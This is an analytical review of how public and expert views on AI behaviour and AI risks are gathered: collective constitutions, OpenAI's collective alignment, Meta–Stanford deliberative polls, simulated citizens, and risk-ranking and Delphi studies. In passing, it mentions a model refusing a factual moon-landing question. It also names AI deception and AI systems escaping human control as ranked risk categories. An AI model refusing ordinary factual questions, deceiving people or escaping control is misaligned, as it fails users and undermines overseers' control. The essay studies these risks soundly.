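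Finally, they turned each statement into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." All the selected principles counted equally. The result shows what participants widely agreed on, but not what they thought mattered most. Participants could agree with every statement without having to choose between them, and Huang and colleagues accept that some principles were probably more important to people than others. Participants who agree on a principle such as fairness may also disagree about what it requires.

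### What the public constitution changed

About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did almost equally well on a general-knowledge test (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and a mathematics test (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful and rated the standard model slightly better on harmlessness. The harmlessness gap was 22 Elo points, which means raters would prefer the standard model in about 53% of comparisons.

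The clearest difference was on a test of social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Each constitution was used in only one training run, so some of the difference could be specific to those runs. The public model also reflected the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give opinions on political questions. It could be more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

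Another of their examples shows how hard it can be to separate the public's contribution from the organisers'. They prompted both models with a principle against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. The public model agreed, while the standard model replied that it didn't have principles in that sense. The principle was only in the public constitution, but the researchers had written it as a seed statement. It still reflects participants' views, because they voted for it.

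### Exercises since 2023

Newer exercises have generally given the public a smaller role in writing the options. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) announced an update to the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI said it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people so that it could include broader public input in future.

The results appeared that August in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For every prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, so participants had much less say in which behaviour to judge than in how to judge it. Someone mainly concerned about job loss or the concentration of power would have found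 it hard to raise that concern.

To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of responses ranked in the same order, random rankings would have scored 50%. But the Spec is open to interpretation, and OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

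Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. Nobody checked with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. The company has kept to this general approach, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

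The Collective Intelligence Project now runs Global Dialogues, a series of consultations with people around the world. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The round asked how far people would trust agents and which trade-offs they would accept, such as between convenience and oversight. The project developed it alongside a deliberative forum with several technology companies. Asking about trade-offs addresses a weakness of the 2023 constitution, where people could agree with every principle, but the organisers have to decide which trade-offs to ask about.

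Anthropic's 2025 survey and interviews reached far more people than its public constitution did, but survey respondents and interviewees could not vote on one another's answers. Such voting distinguishes a wiki survey from a very large questionnaire.

### The legitimacy objection

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, welcomes the collective constitution as a step towards more democratic AI, but objects that it is a kind of majority rule. Principles that most participants chose would also govern how the model treats people who rejected them.

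The organisers' main answer is group-aware consensus, which they adopted partly to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". This measure protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to identify them as a group. Suppose 95% of people support a rule and the other 5% oppose it because it would harm them. If the software sorts participants into two groups and puts all the opponents in the larger one, which contains about 65% of participants, the rule has 92% support in that group and 100% in the other. It scores 0.92, close to the highest score that any statement received.

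Breaking down the votes by demographic group would show whether this had happened to, say, older or poorer participants. Huang and colleagues decided against it to protect people's privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. Those are fair reasons, but without the breakdown, the objection remains partly unanswered.

Their second answer is that a procedure can be fair even if people disagree with its result. Every participant had an equal chance to vote and propose rules. This is a better defence of how participants were treated relative to one another than of how much power they had relative to the organisers, who chose the seeds, the deletions, the grouping method and the cut-off. Huang and colleagues tried to edit as little as possible, published the anonymised data and code, and suggested that future work test how much such choices affect the result. They also say they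 want to avoid strong claims about the will of the American public.

OpenAI concedes that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough, because people find those steps harder to interpret. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that public input should be tied to actual decisions. Both the 2023 risk exercise and OpenAI's 2025 work fell short of that, because the company could reject whatever the public said. A better list or a fairer voting rule would have made the results more accurate without giving participants more power over what OpenAI did with the results.

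## Deliberative polls on AI

People who vote in a wiki survey may never have thought about a statement before seeing it. A deliberative poll gives participants information and time to discuss an issue, and surveys them before and after. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) describe its goal as revealing what a small but representative version of the public would think about an issue after considering it properly.

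That is a bigger claim than an ordinary poll's, which depends mainly on a good sample and a fair question. For a deliberative poll, participants must also become better informed without being steered by the organisers.

### From recruitment to the final survey

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several deliberative polls on AI, most of them with Meta. A polling firm recruits a sample, and everyone answers an opinion survey before seeing any materials. The organisers then randomly invite some people to deliberate and put others in a control group. Participants receive a briefing, checked by outside advisers, that gives arguments for and against each proposal on the agenda.

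In the discussions described in *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), groups of typically 5 to 12 people meet by video, and software moderates. The software runs a queue of speakers, gives each up to 45 seconds, nudges people who haven't spoken and intervenes if someone is uncivil. Each group works through the agenda, then writes and ranks questions for a panel of experts with competing views. After several rounds of discussion and expert sessions, participants answer the survey again.

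The control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion. Without it, the organisers couldn't tell how much participants' views would have changed anyway, for example because of something in the news or because the first survey made them think about the topic.

### The 2023 forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab held a weekend forum on how AI chatbots should deal with their users, with separate samples in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

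YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 (38.9%) completed the forum. Of the 1,502 people assigned to the control group, 1,108 (73.8%) answered both surveys.

Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, and they weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education. But fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed took part, and all of them had volunteered for a weekend of talking about AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while only 58% of Americans had even heard of ChatGPT, according to the figure Huang and colleagues used for their public constitution that same year. Weighting by age and education doesn't correct for this enthusiasm about AI.

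Besides rating policy proposals, participants said whether they agreed with eight statements about chatbots, of which five were about risks and three about benefits. The table shows the share of Americans who agreed.

| Statement | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may misinterpret questions or give wrong answers | 73.7% | 73.5% | −0.2 |
| Chatbots are saving companies time and resources | 70.9% | 75.3% | +4.4 |
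| Chatbots raise concerns about privacy and data security | 70.5% | 72.8% | +2.3 |
| Chatbots will lead students to lose the ability to think critically | 63.0% | 62.3% | −0.7 |
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | 57.3% | 69.0% | +11.7 |
| Chatbots are helping people become more creative | 55.0% | 59.7% | +4.7 |
| Chatbots increase the spread of fake news | 49.9% | 50.0% | +0.1 |
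| People will feel less lonely with chatbots | 39.9% | 45.6% | +5.7 |

The statement with the most agreement changed from a risk, that chatbots make mistakes, to a benefit, that they save companies time. Americans were as likely as before to agree with the first, but more of them now agreed with the second. The five risks stayed in the same order, except that bias moved above harm to students' critical thinking.

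Worry about students fell in all four countries, though by less than a percentage point in the United States. The biggest drop was in Brazil, from 59.9% to 52.8%. In Spain, the risk to students had drawn the most agreement, at 69.2%, but it fell to third, behind privacy and wrong answers.

These percentages are a poor guide to which risks people consider most important. Participants judged whether each statement was true, and some statements are much easier to accept than others. Hardly anyone could deny that a chatbot "may" misinterpret a question, while the statement about students was that harm *will* happen. Someone could agree with the first, disagree with the second, and still care far more about schools.

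It is also puzzling that Chang and colleagues mark the 2.9-point rise in Brazilians' agreement about bias as statistically significant, but not the 11.7-point rise among Americans. This is probably because the tests compare average ratings, which can barely change even when the share of people who agree rises a lot.

### Subtracting the control group's change

The report doesn't show how the control group's views on the eight statements changed, so the forum can't claim credit for the rise in concern about bias. For 36 policy proposals, which people rated from 0 to 10, it does give the comparison, known as a difference in differences:

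effect = (participants' change) − (controls' change).

The table gives the largest effect in each country, along with a German result that shows why the subtraction matters.

| Country | Proposal | Participants' change | Controls' change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Rely mainly on the user's national organisations for information | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
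| Spain | Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| United States | Use past conversations without telling the user | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Germany | Make chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |

German participants' average rating on humanlike chatbots fell by 0.69 after deliberation, while the control group's average fell by 0.50 without it. The 0.69 drop is highly significant in a simple before-and-after comparison, but the 0.19 difference between the groups could easily be chance.

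Participants' views changed significantly more than the controls' on 7 of the 36 proposals in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. In total, 30 of 144 results were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. So the forum changed opinions, but the American evidence is weak because about two of the four results there could be due to chance.

The most consistent effects concerned consent. Compared with the controls, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States became more opposed to chatbots using past conversations without the user's knowledge, and more supportive of it if users know and can delete the conversations. The effects in Germany were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant.

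Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the two German groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began. Random assignment should make such gaps rare, but only 40% of the invited Germans took part, compared with 81% of the control group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed. The largest German effect came more from a fall among the controls than from a rise among the participants. The controls had started 0.7 points higher on that proposal, and if part of that gap was chance, it would have tended to shrink by the second survey even without the forum.

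### Forums since 2023

| Forum | Countries | Participants | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 1,033 |
| AI policy, October 2025 | United States, with a separate Colorado sample | 202 and 52 | 273 and 67 |
| AI agents, industry-wide, November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | – |
| AI wearables, November 2025 | India, United States | 550, including 319 in the United States | – |

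The figures for the 2024 forum come from Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The total for the wearables forum comes from Meta's list of its forums. In 2024, participants rated 19 proposals about AI agents. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, reports that they preferred agents that let users choose what the agent remembers and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without making clear what they are doing. Meta's own summary opens with the finding that the public in these countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI". Both descriptions may be fair, but they would lead to quite different headlines.

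After deliberating in 2024, participants were less likely to agree that AI will make people feel less lonely. In 2023, agreement with almost the same statement rose after deliberation in all four countries, though by only 0.1 points in Brazil. People's conclusions about a claim after deliberating may thus depend on the country, the year and the briefing.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the October 2025 poll, in which participants discussed proposals from Colorado's AI act. The act regulates algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. This makes the results directly useful to legislators, but the act doesn't deal with generative AI, so many of the risks in other surveys were off the agenda. The Colorado sample also had only 52 people, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points on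 a percentage.

The six companies in the industry-wide forum were Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to the complex tasks if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from location or language. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that more companies will join a forum in 2026.

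The result about high-risk tasks comes closer to a ranking of risks than any other result from these forums, but it ranks uses of AI rather than harms. Someone wary of a medical agent might fear a wrong diagnosis, a leak of her records or the loss of her doctor.

### When "don't know" disappears

The forum on wearable devices such as AI glasses shows how easily readers can misinterpret a deliberative poll. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the American participants gives these results for the proposal that people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public.

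| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| In the middle | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| Oppose | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Don't know or no answer | 10.7% | 1.7% |
| Average rating, 0–10 | 6.76 | 7.06 |

After deliberation, support rose by almost nine points, "don't know" fell by nine points, and opposition hardly changed. This suggests that the added support came mostly from people who previously had no opinion, not from people who changed their minds. The average rating, which leaves out people who gave no rating, rose by only 0.3, and a change of that size could well be chance (p = 0.16).

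Among people who gave an opinion, support rose from 66% (59.2 / 89.3) before the forum to 69% (67.9 / 98.3) afterwards. Most of the nine-point rise among all participants therefore seems to come from people forming an opinion, mostly a favourable one, rather than from people changing their minds.

After deliberation, both support and opposition rose for another proposal, glasses that work out what to record but ask permission first. The share in favour went from 41.3% to 46.0% and the share against from 29.4% to 32.9%, while the average rating barely changed. Campaigners on either side could cite an accurate figure as evidence that deliberation had helped their cause.

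Deliberation could change a ranking of AI risks, because people are more likely to start with no opinion about unfamiliar risks. Suppose 70% of people are concerned about job loss, 28% are not and 2% don't know. For loss of control, 60% are concerned, 15% are not and 25% don't know. If everyone forms an opinion during the forum, and the undecided split in the same proportions as those who already had an opinion, concern about job loss rises to 71% and concern about loss of control to 80%. Loss of control now ranks first, even though nobody who already had an opinion has changed it.

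The new ranking wouldn't be wrong, but it would be a mistake to describe newly formed opinions as people changing their minds. Deliberation is largely meant to help people form opinions, and it seems to do so. Goyal and colleagues report that in the 2023 forum, "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants, but only from 8.3% to 8.2% in the control group.

Some of the changes in the wearables forum were real shifts in opinion. Support for having no rules on using the glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, even though fewer people said "don't know", and its average rating fell from 4.2 to 3.2. "No rules" dropped below "governments should decide" on both measures. When both measures give the same order, readers can be more confident that the order has changed. But the report compares participants with controls only before the event, so we can't tell how much of this shift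 would have happened anyway.

### Whether people reconsider

Average ratings can also hide changes of mind. If half the group becomes more worried about a risk and the other half becomes less worried, the average stays the same. Goyal and colleagues therefore measured "opinion mixing", which is how much people change places relative to one another on a question. They used Kendall's rank correlation:

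τ = (pairs of people in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

If Ana supports a proposal more than Ben both before and after the forum, the pair keeps its order. If Ben supports it more than Ana afterward, the order is reversed. When everyone's support rises by the same amount, no pair changes order and τ is 1.

In the 2023 forum, the typical τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, and participants mixed more than controls on 41 of 44 questions. A larger Meta forum on the metaverse in 2022, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, showed the same pattern on 69 of 71 questions. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people reconsidered their positions instead of shifting together.

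The difference is very consistent but small. The τ values imply that about 34% of pairs swapped places among participants in 2023, compared with 31% among controls. Most of the mixing happens even when people simply answer the same question twice, much as Zaller and Feldman would expect. We would also see extra mixing if the weekend had left people confused and answering more randomly, so we can't tell from τ alone whether they were responding to reasons.

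Goyal and colleagues looked for better evidence in a 2021 deliberation with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. A language model scored 6,232 statements from the transcripts on how far they supported a proposal, whether they included examples or anecdotes, and whether they introduced new ideas. When a group's discussion was more supportive of a proposal, its members' opinions moved further in favour of it, including those of people who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

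This fits the idea that people respond to well-supported arguments, though there was no control group and the analysis can't establish cause. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that an anecdote makes one risk more vivid than the others. A woman whose group includes someone with a story about a deepfake scam may leave more worried about scams than she would have in another group. Having many groups helps average this out across a forum, but not if everyone's briefing contains the same story.

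Deliberation doesn't reliably reduce disagreement, either. Disagreement among those who deliberated grew on 39% of the questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023, while the controls' answers moved closer together on nearly every question.

### Deliberation as a cure for survey design effects

Deliberation might well reduce the simplest order effects. If people answer from whatever considerations are on their minds, someone who has spent a weekend hearing both sides should be less influenced by the previous question. But a before-and-after comparison can't show this unless the organisers randomise the question order in both surveys and check whether its effect shrinks. Another survey a few months later would show whether the new opinions last.

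The discussion can also create order effects. Groups that meet in parallel all use the same agenda, so if one group discusses bias before privacy, they all do. Varying the order of topics between groups would show whether the order matters.

A more serious problem is that deliberation can't correct the survey's list of options. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, which was about how chatbots should behave. None of the five risk statements mentioned job loss or loss of control. According to Chang and colleagues, participants brought up job losses in their discussions, but they couldn't add the issue to the closing survey. In this respect, a wiki survey gives the public more influence than a deliberative poll.

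Most forums also have people rate each proposal separately, so nobody has to say which risk matters more. (A method from Carnegie Mellon University does combine study and discussion with ranking.)

The wording of a proposal can also favor one side. Participants in the 2023 survey were asked whether chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", which names a benefit but no risk. They still turned against doing this without the user's knowledge, so they weren't simply following the wording. But support for doing it with consent might have been lower if the proposal had mentioned data leaks.

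Participants may also not have become well informed. The briefings for the 2023 forum contained the answers to all five knowledge questions, but the share of Americans who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or produce false information, rose only from 34% to 50%. Among Americans in the wearables forum, the share who could pick out the correct description of advanced "frontier" AI rose from 51% to 79%, but only 13% knew what kind of data language models use, hardly more than before. The results show what people think after a weekend of learning, which may differ from what they would think if they were well informed.

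Fishkin and his colleagues respond to worries about bias by pointing out that an outside committee vets the briefing, the experts disagree with one another, and the participants write the questions for the experts. Organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project checked the materials for the industry-wide forum. Participants rate the events highly, though 20% of the Americans in the wearables forum agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

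These safeguards protect well against a one-sided briefing but less well against a narrow agenda. A committee can confirm that the arguments about AI glasses are balanced without asking whether glasses are the topic the public most wants to discuss.

The lab also argues that unchanged opinions are worth reporting, because people have kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, but it means almost any result can count as the public's considered judgement. To find out whether the process biases people, the organisers would have to vary it, for instance by giving randomly assigned groups briefings written by different people.

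Sponsorship would be worth testing in the same way. The share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by between 1 and 12 points in every country in the 2023 and 2024 forums, and among the Americans in the wearables forum. Learning about AI may make people like it more, but so may spending a weekend as the guest of an AI company, on a platform that uses AI. The published figures for this question don't include the control groups, which wouldn't separate the two explanations anyway because they had neither the information nor the event. A third group that gets the same event under a different sponsor's name would help.

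Fishkin says such forums are "building trust" as well as better technology. That gives companies a reason to run them even if the results change nothing. Meta promises to report periodically on how its forums affect its decisions, but this does not commit it to acting on the results.

Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence their users. They argue that people who disagree about where opinion should go can still agree on a fair way of changing it. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models, most about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls. Across the proposals, the models tended to shift opinions in the same direction as the polls had. People who talked with the models about travel instead showed no such pattern.

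This is some evidence that the polls' results don't depend on one particular briefing or group of experts. It also suggests that a ten-minute chatbot conversation can produce some of the same shifts without discussion among citizens. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which narrowed in the original polls, stayed about the same after the chatbot conversations.

### Simulated citizens

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, and language models simulating citizens could replace the participants. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this against a real poll from 2017, when South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. With each of six language models, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from the age, sex, province, occupation and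 party of real survey respondents. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated for three rounds in groups of six.

| Share in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Simulated panels, lowest to highest | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |

The simulated panels' views differed from the real panel's from the start, and they shifted when the real panel's did not. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel recommended resuming it. The models correctly stated the real outcome when asked directly, and disguising the plant's name made little difference.

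In related experiments on other Korean policy questions, groups of simulated citizens ended up in nearly the same place whether or not their members could see one another's contributions. When they could, the discussions looked convincing, as the simulated citizens responded to one another, gave reasons and often changed sides. In the reactor test, simulated citizens were also less likely to change sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when the same argument had no named source.

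The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the real panel had a three-day session with expert presentations and moderators. But that can't explain the errors at the start, before any discussion. Jang and colleagues suggest that simulations might still help raise arguments and perspectives for people to consider. An organiser could use a simulation to look for arguments missing from a briefing, then leave the deliberation to people.

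## Structured ranking by expert panels and lay groups

Deliberative polls show which AI policies people support after a weekend of discussion, but they rarely ask participants to rank the risks. Other researchers have developed methods for ranking risks, mostly to help regulators decide which hazards to tackle first.

Much of this work followed a 1987 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Unfinished Business*. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems. They found that the agency's priorities matched public concern better than they matched the experts' own estimates of risk. The public worried a great deal about hazardous waste sites, which the experts mostly considered a medium or low risk. The experts were more worried about radon in homes and global warming, which got less attention.

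The difference between the two lists doesn't prove the public was wrong, because the experts had deliberately ignored whether people took a risk voluntarily and whether it fell on them fairly. Someone who lives beside a chemical dump may know that radon kills more people and still want the government to deal with the dump first, because a company put it there. Comparing the lists can't show whether the public and the experts disagreed about the facts or about what matters.

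### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University spent much of the following decade designing a better procedure. Fischhoff (1995) set out a general version in *Ranking Risks*, and Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) described the full method in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*. They complained that earlier exercises had used widely varying categories, that the materials made risks hard to compare, and that nobody had checked whether a second exercise would give the same ranking.

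The method works as follows:

1. Experts define the risks and sort them into categories.
2. They choose the attributes that people need for comparing the risks, such as expected deaths, injuries, scientific uncertainty and how far people can control their own exposure.
3. They describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout, so that participants can look up the same facts about each one.
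4. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks, first alone and then in a small group.
5. Participants also say how much each attribute matters to them. The organisers use these weights to calculate another ranking and compare it with the one from step 4.

The calculated ranking gives each risk x the score

S(x) = Σ w(a) v(a, x), summed over all attributes a,

where w(a) is the weight of an attribute and v(a, x) is how badly the risk does on it. Suppose a parent gives deaths a weight of 0.6, injuries 0.3 and lack of control 0.1, and the summary sheets for three risks at a school translate into these values:

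| Risk | Deaths | Injuries | Lack of control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus crashes | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Team sports | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Lightning | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

If she had put team sports first when she ranked the risks directly, her two rankings would conflict. She might have underestimated how much injuries matter to her, or forgotten how few children die playing football. The conflict would give her a specific question to think about, which an ordinary survey would not.

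Florig and colleagues built a test case with 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, then tried the method on 218 risk managers. The direct and calculated rankings agreed reasonably well for both individuals and groups. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Both kinds of agreement were weaker for one set of risks that the researchers call "high-variance". Participants were highly satisfied with their group's decisions.

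People can agree on a ranking while disagreeing about the reasons because some risks are worse in nearly every respect. In the example above, bus crashes score worse than lightning on all three attributes, so no set of weights could rank lightning as the worse risk. Bus crashes and team sports are closer, and if the parent swapped her weights for deaths and injuries, team sports would lead by 0.67 to 0.56.

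The test was fairly easy, because risk managers are used to comparing hazards and none of them had a child at the fictitious school. Consistency between the two rankings also doesn't show that they are accurate, since both draw on the same summary sheets. If the experts had underestimated the danger from buses, the rankings would still have matched, but both would have been wrong.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared rankings of homeland security risks from the deliberative method with rankings from a nationally representative survey, and concluded that the deliberative method produced more informed rankings with less evidence of bias. But the two sets of rankings came from different people, and the deliberators had read information chosen by experts, so some of the improvement may just mean that they accepted what they had read.

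Writing the summary sheets would be the hardest part of using this method for AI. An expert can look up how many children die in bus crashes, but a sheet on loss of control would have to report a range of opinions so that participants don't mistake one expert's guess for a fact.

A ranking also doesn't show how much worse one risk is than another. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security considered the method for diverse threats, and notes that an order alone does not indicate how large the risks are. If loss of control ranks above misinformation, a government dividing a budget still needs to know whether it is slightly worse or a thousand times worse.

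### Why categories matter before anyone ranks them

In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (2000), M. Granger Morgan and three Carnegie Mellon colleagues argued that grouping hazards differently can produce quite different rankings, and that choosing a grouping involves value judgements. They did not test this experimentally, but experiments on splitting a category also suggest that grouping affects rankings.

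The 1987 list's 31 entries mixed pollutants, such as radon, with routes of exposure, such as drinking water, and groups of exposed people, such as workers. A farm pesticide that gets into a well could reasonably count under more than one entry. If officials had grouped everything by pollutant, pesticides might have ranked higher, even if nobody had changed their mind about how harmful they were.

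The right categories depend on the decision the ranking is meant to inform. A regulator responsible for drinking water needs drinking water on the list, while a campaigner against pesticides needs pesticides. The best organisers can do is choose categories that fit the decision, explain the choice, and check whether a different grouping would change the order.

### Priorities that don't follow the death toll

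In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman tested whether misjudging the danger is why people's priorities don't match death tolls. In the study, 3,000 Americans compared pairs of risks from a list of 100 life-threatening ones on nine dimensions, including how much harm a risk causes, how unfair it is to its victims and how far the government has a duty to protect people from it.

Respondents' perceptions of how deadly each risk was had a correlation of 0.82 with actual deaths. But their judgements about victims and the role of government explained more of the variation in their priorities than these perceptions did. This pattern held for both Republicans and Democrats and at different levels of education.

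Respondents ranked terrorism third among their priorities but only 51st for deaths, close to bicycle accidents and tornadoes. They considered it more unfair to its victims than anything except child abuse, and thought only nuclear war gave the government a stronger duty to protect people. They already know that few Americans die in terrorist attacks, so telling them this would probably not change their minds.

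Friedman concedes that people may use these judgements to defend policies they support for other reasons. A voter who wants more money for counterterrorism could call terrorism exceptionally unfair to help her case. The survey shows how people justify their priorities, but it is weaker evidence of why they hold them.

It is also unclear how far the 0.82 would apply to AI. Friedman argues that people learn the size of common risks from doctors and from what happens to people they know. Nobody knows anyone killed by an AI system that escaped human control, so factual mistakes may matter more in rankings of AI risks. The study also covered only threats to life, so it doesn't show how people would weigh job loss against them.

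The finding about values seems more likely to carry over. A fake nude image of a schoolgirl harms one person who did nothing to invite it, and many people would say the government has a duty to stop it. They could rank such images above a financial risk to investors that they know is larger. An organiser who wants to understand a public ranking of AI risks should ask about fairness and responsibility as well as likelihood and harm.

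### A Delphi study of AI risks

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop them from deferring to whoever is most senior.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other participants joined through a public form or professional networks. 214 experts finished all three rounds.

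The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

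The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. The table compares the rankings these answers produce for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Expected severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Chosen as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
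| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not in top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Not in top five |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. An AI model that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both categories.

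Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, changes rank the most in this table. It ties for first on severity, comes fourth of the five on catastrophe, and falls to 7% with mitigations. That puts it below both environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), neither of which is among the five most severe risks. Co-author Peter Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. A race would presumably do its damage through another risk on the list, such as a cyberattack, so experts may have counted the same harm twice.

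Two risks can have the same expected severity but very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose the panel gives one risk 20 points for catastrophic harm, 30 for severe, 30 for substantial and 20 for minor. It gives another 10, 40, 40 and 10. Both average 3.5 on the five-point scale, but catastrophe is twice as likely for the first.

The average treats each step on the scale as equally large, although financial losses grow roughly a hundredfold with each level. If a severe outcome costs $1 billion and a catastrophic one $100 billion, the expected losses in the example are about $20 billion and $10 billion. Ranking by average severity therefore gives the chance of catastrophe far too little weight for a reader who cares about total losses.

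The order within the top five is also uncertain. Their average severities differ by only 0.05 points, and the 95% confidence intervals for catastrophe overlap a good deal, for example 16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0–21.6% for competitive dynamics. Reporting these five as a group would be safer than ranking one of them first.

### Why severity and concern gave different orders

Disinformation and influence campaigns ranked third among the experts' top concerns (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share the same basic facts, tied for fourth with dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Neither disinformation nor loss of consensus reality was in the top five for severity. The difference was even larger for overreliance on AI, which ranked 20th for severity but eighth for concern.

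The difference may partly reflect who answered. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one, but everyone could choose any of the 24 risks as a concern. People who study a risk may come to see it as unusually severe, or may have joined the field because they already did. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, so the estimate of a 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations comes from a small and possibly unusual group.

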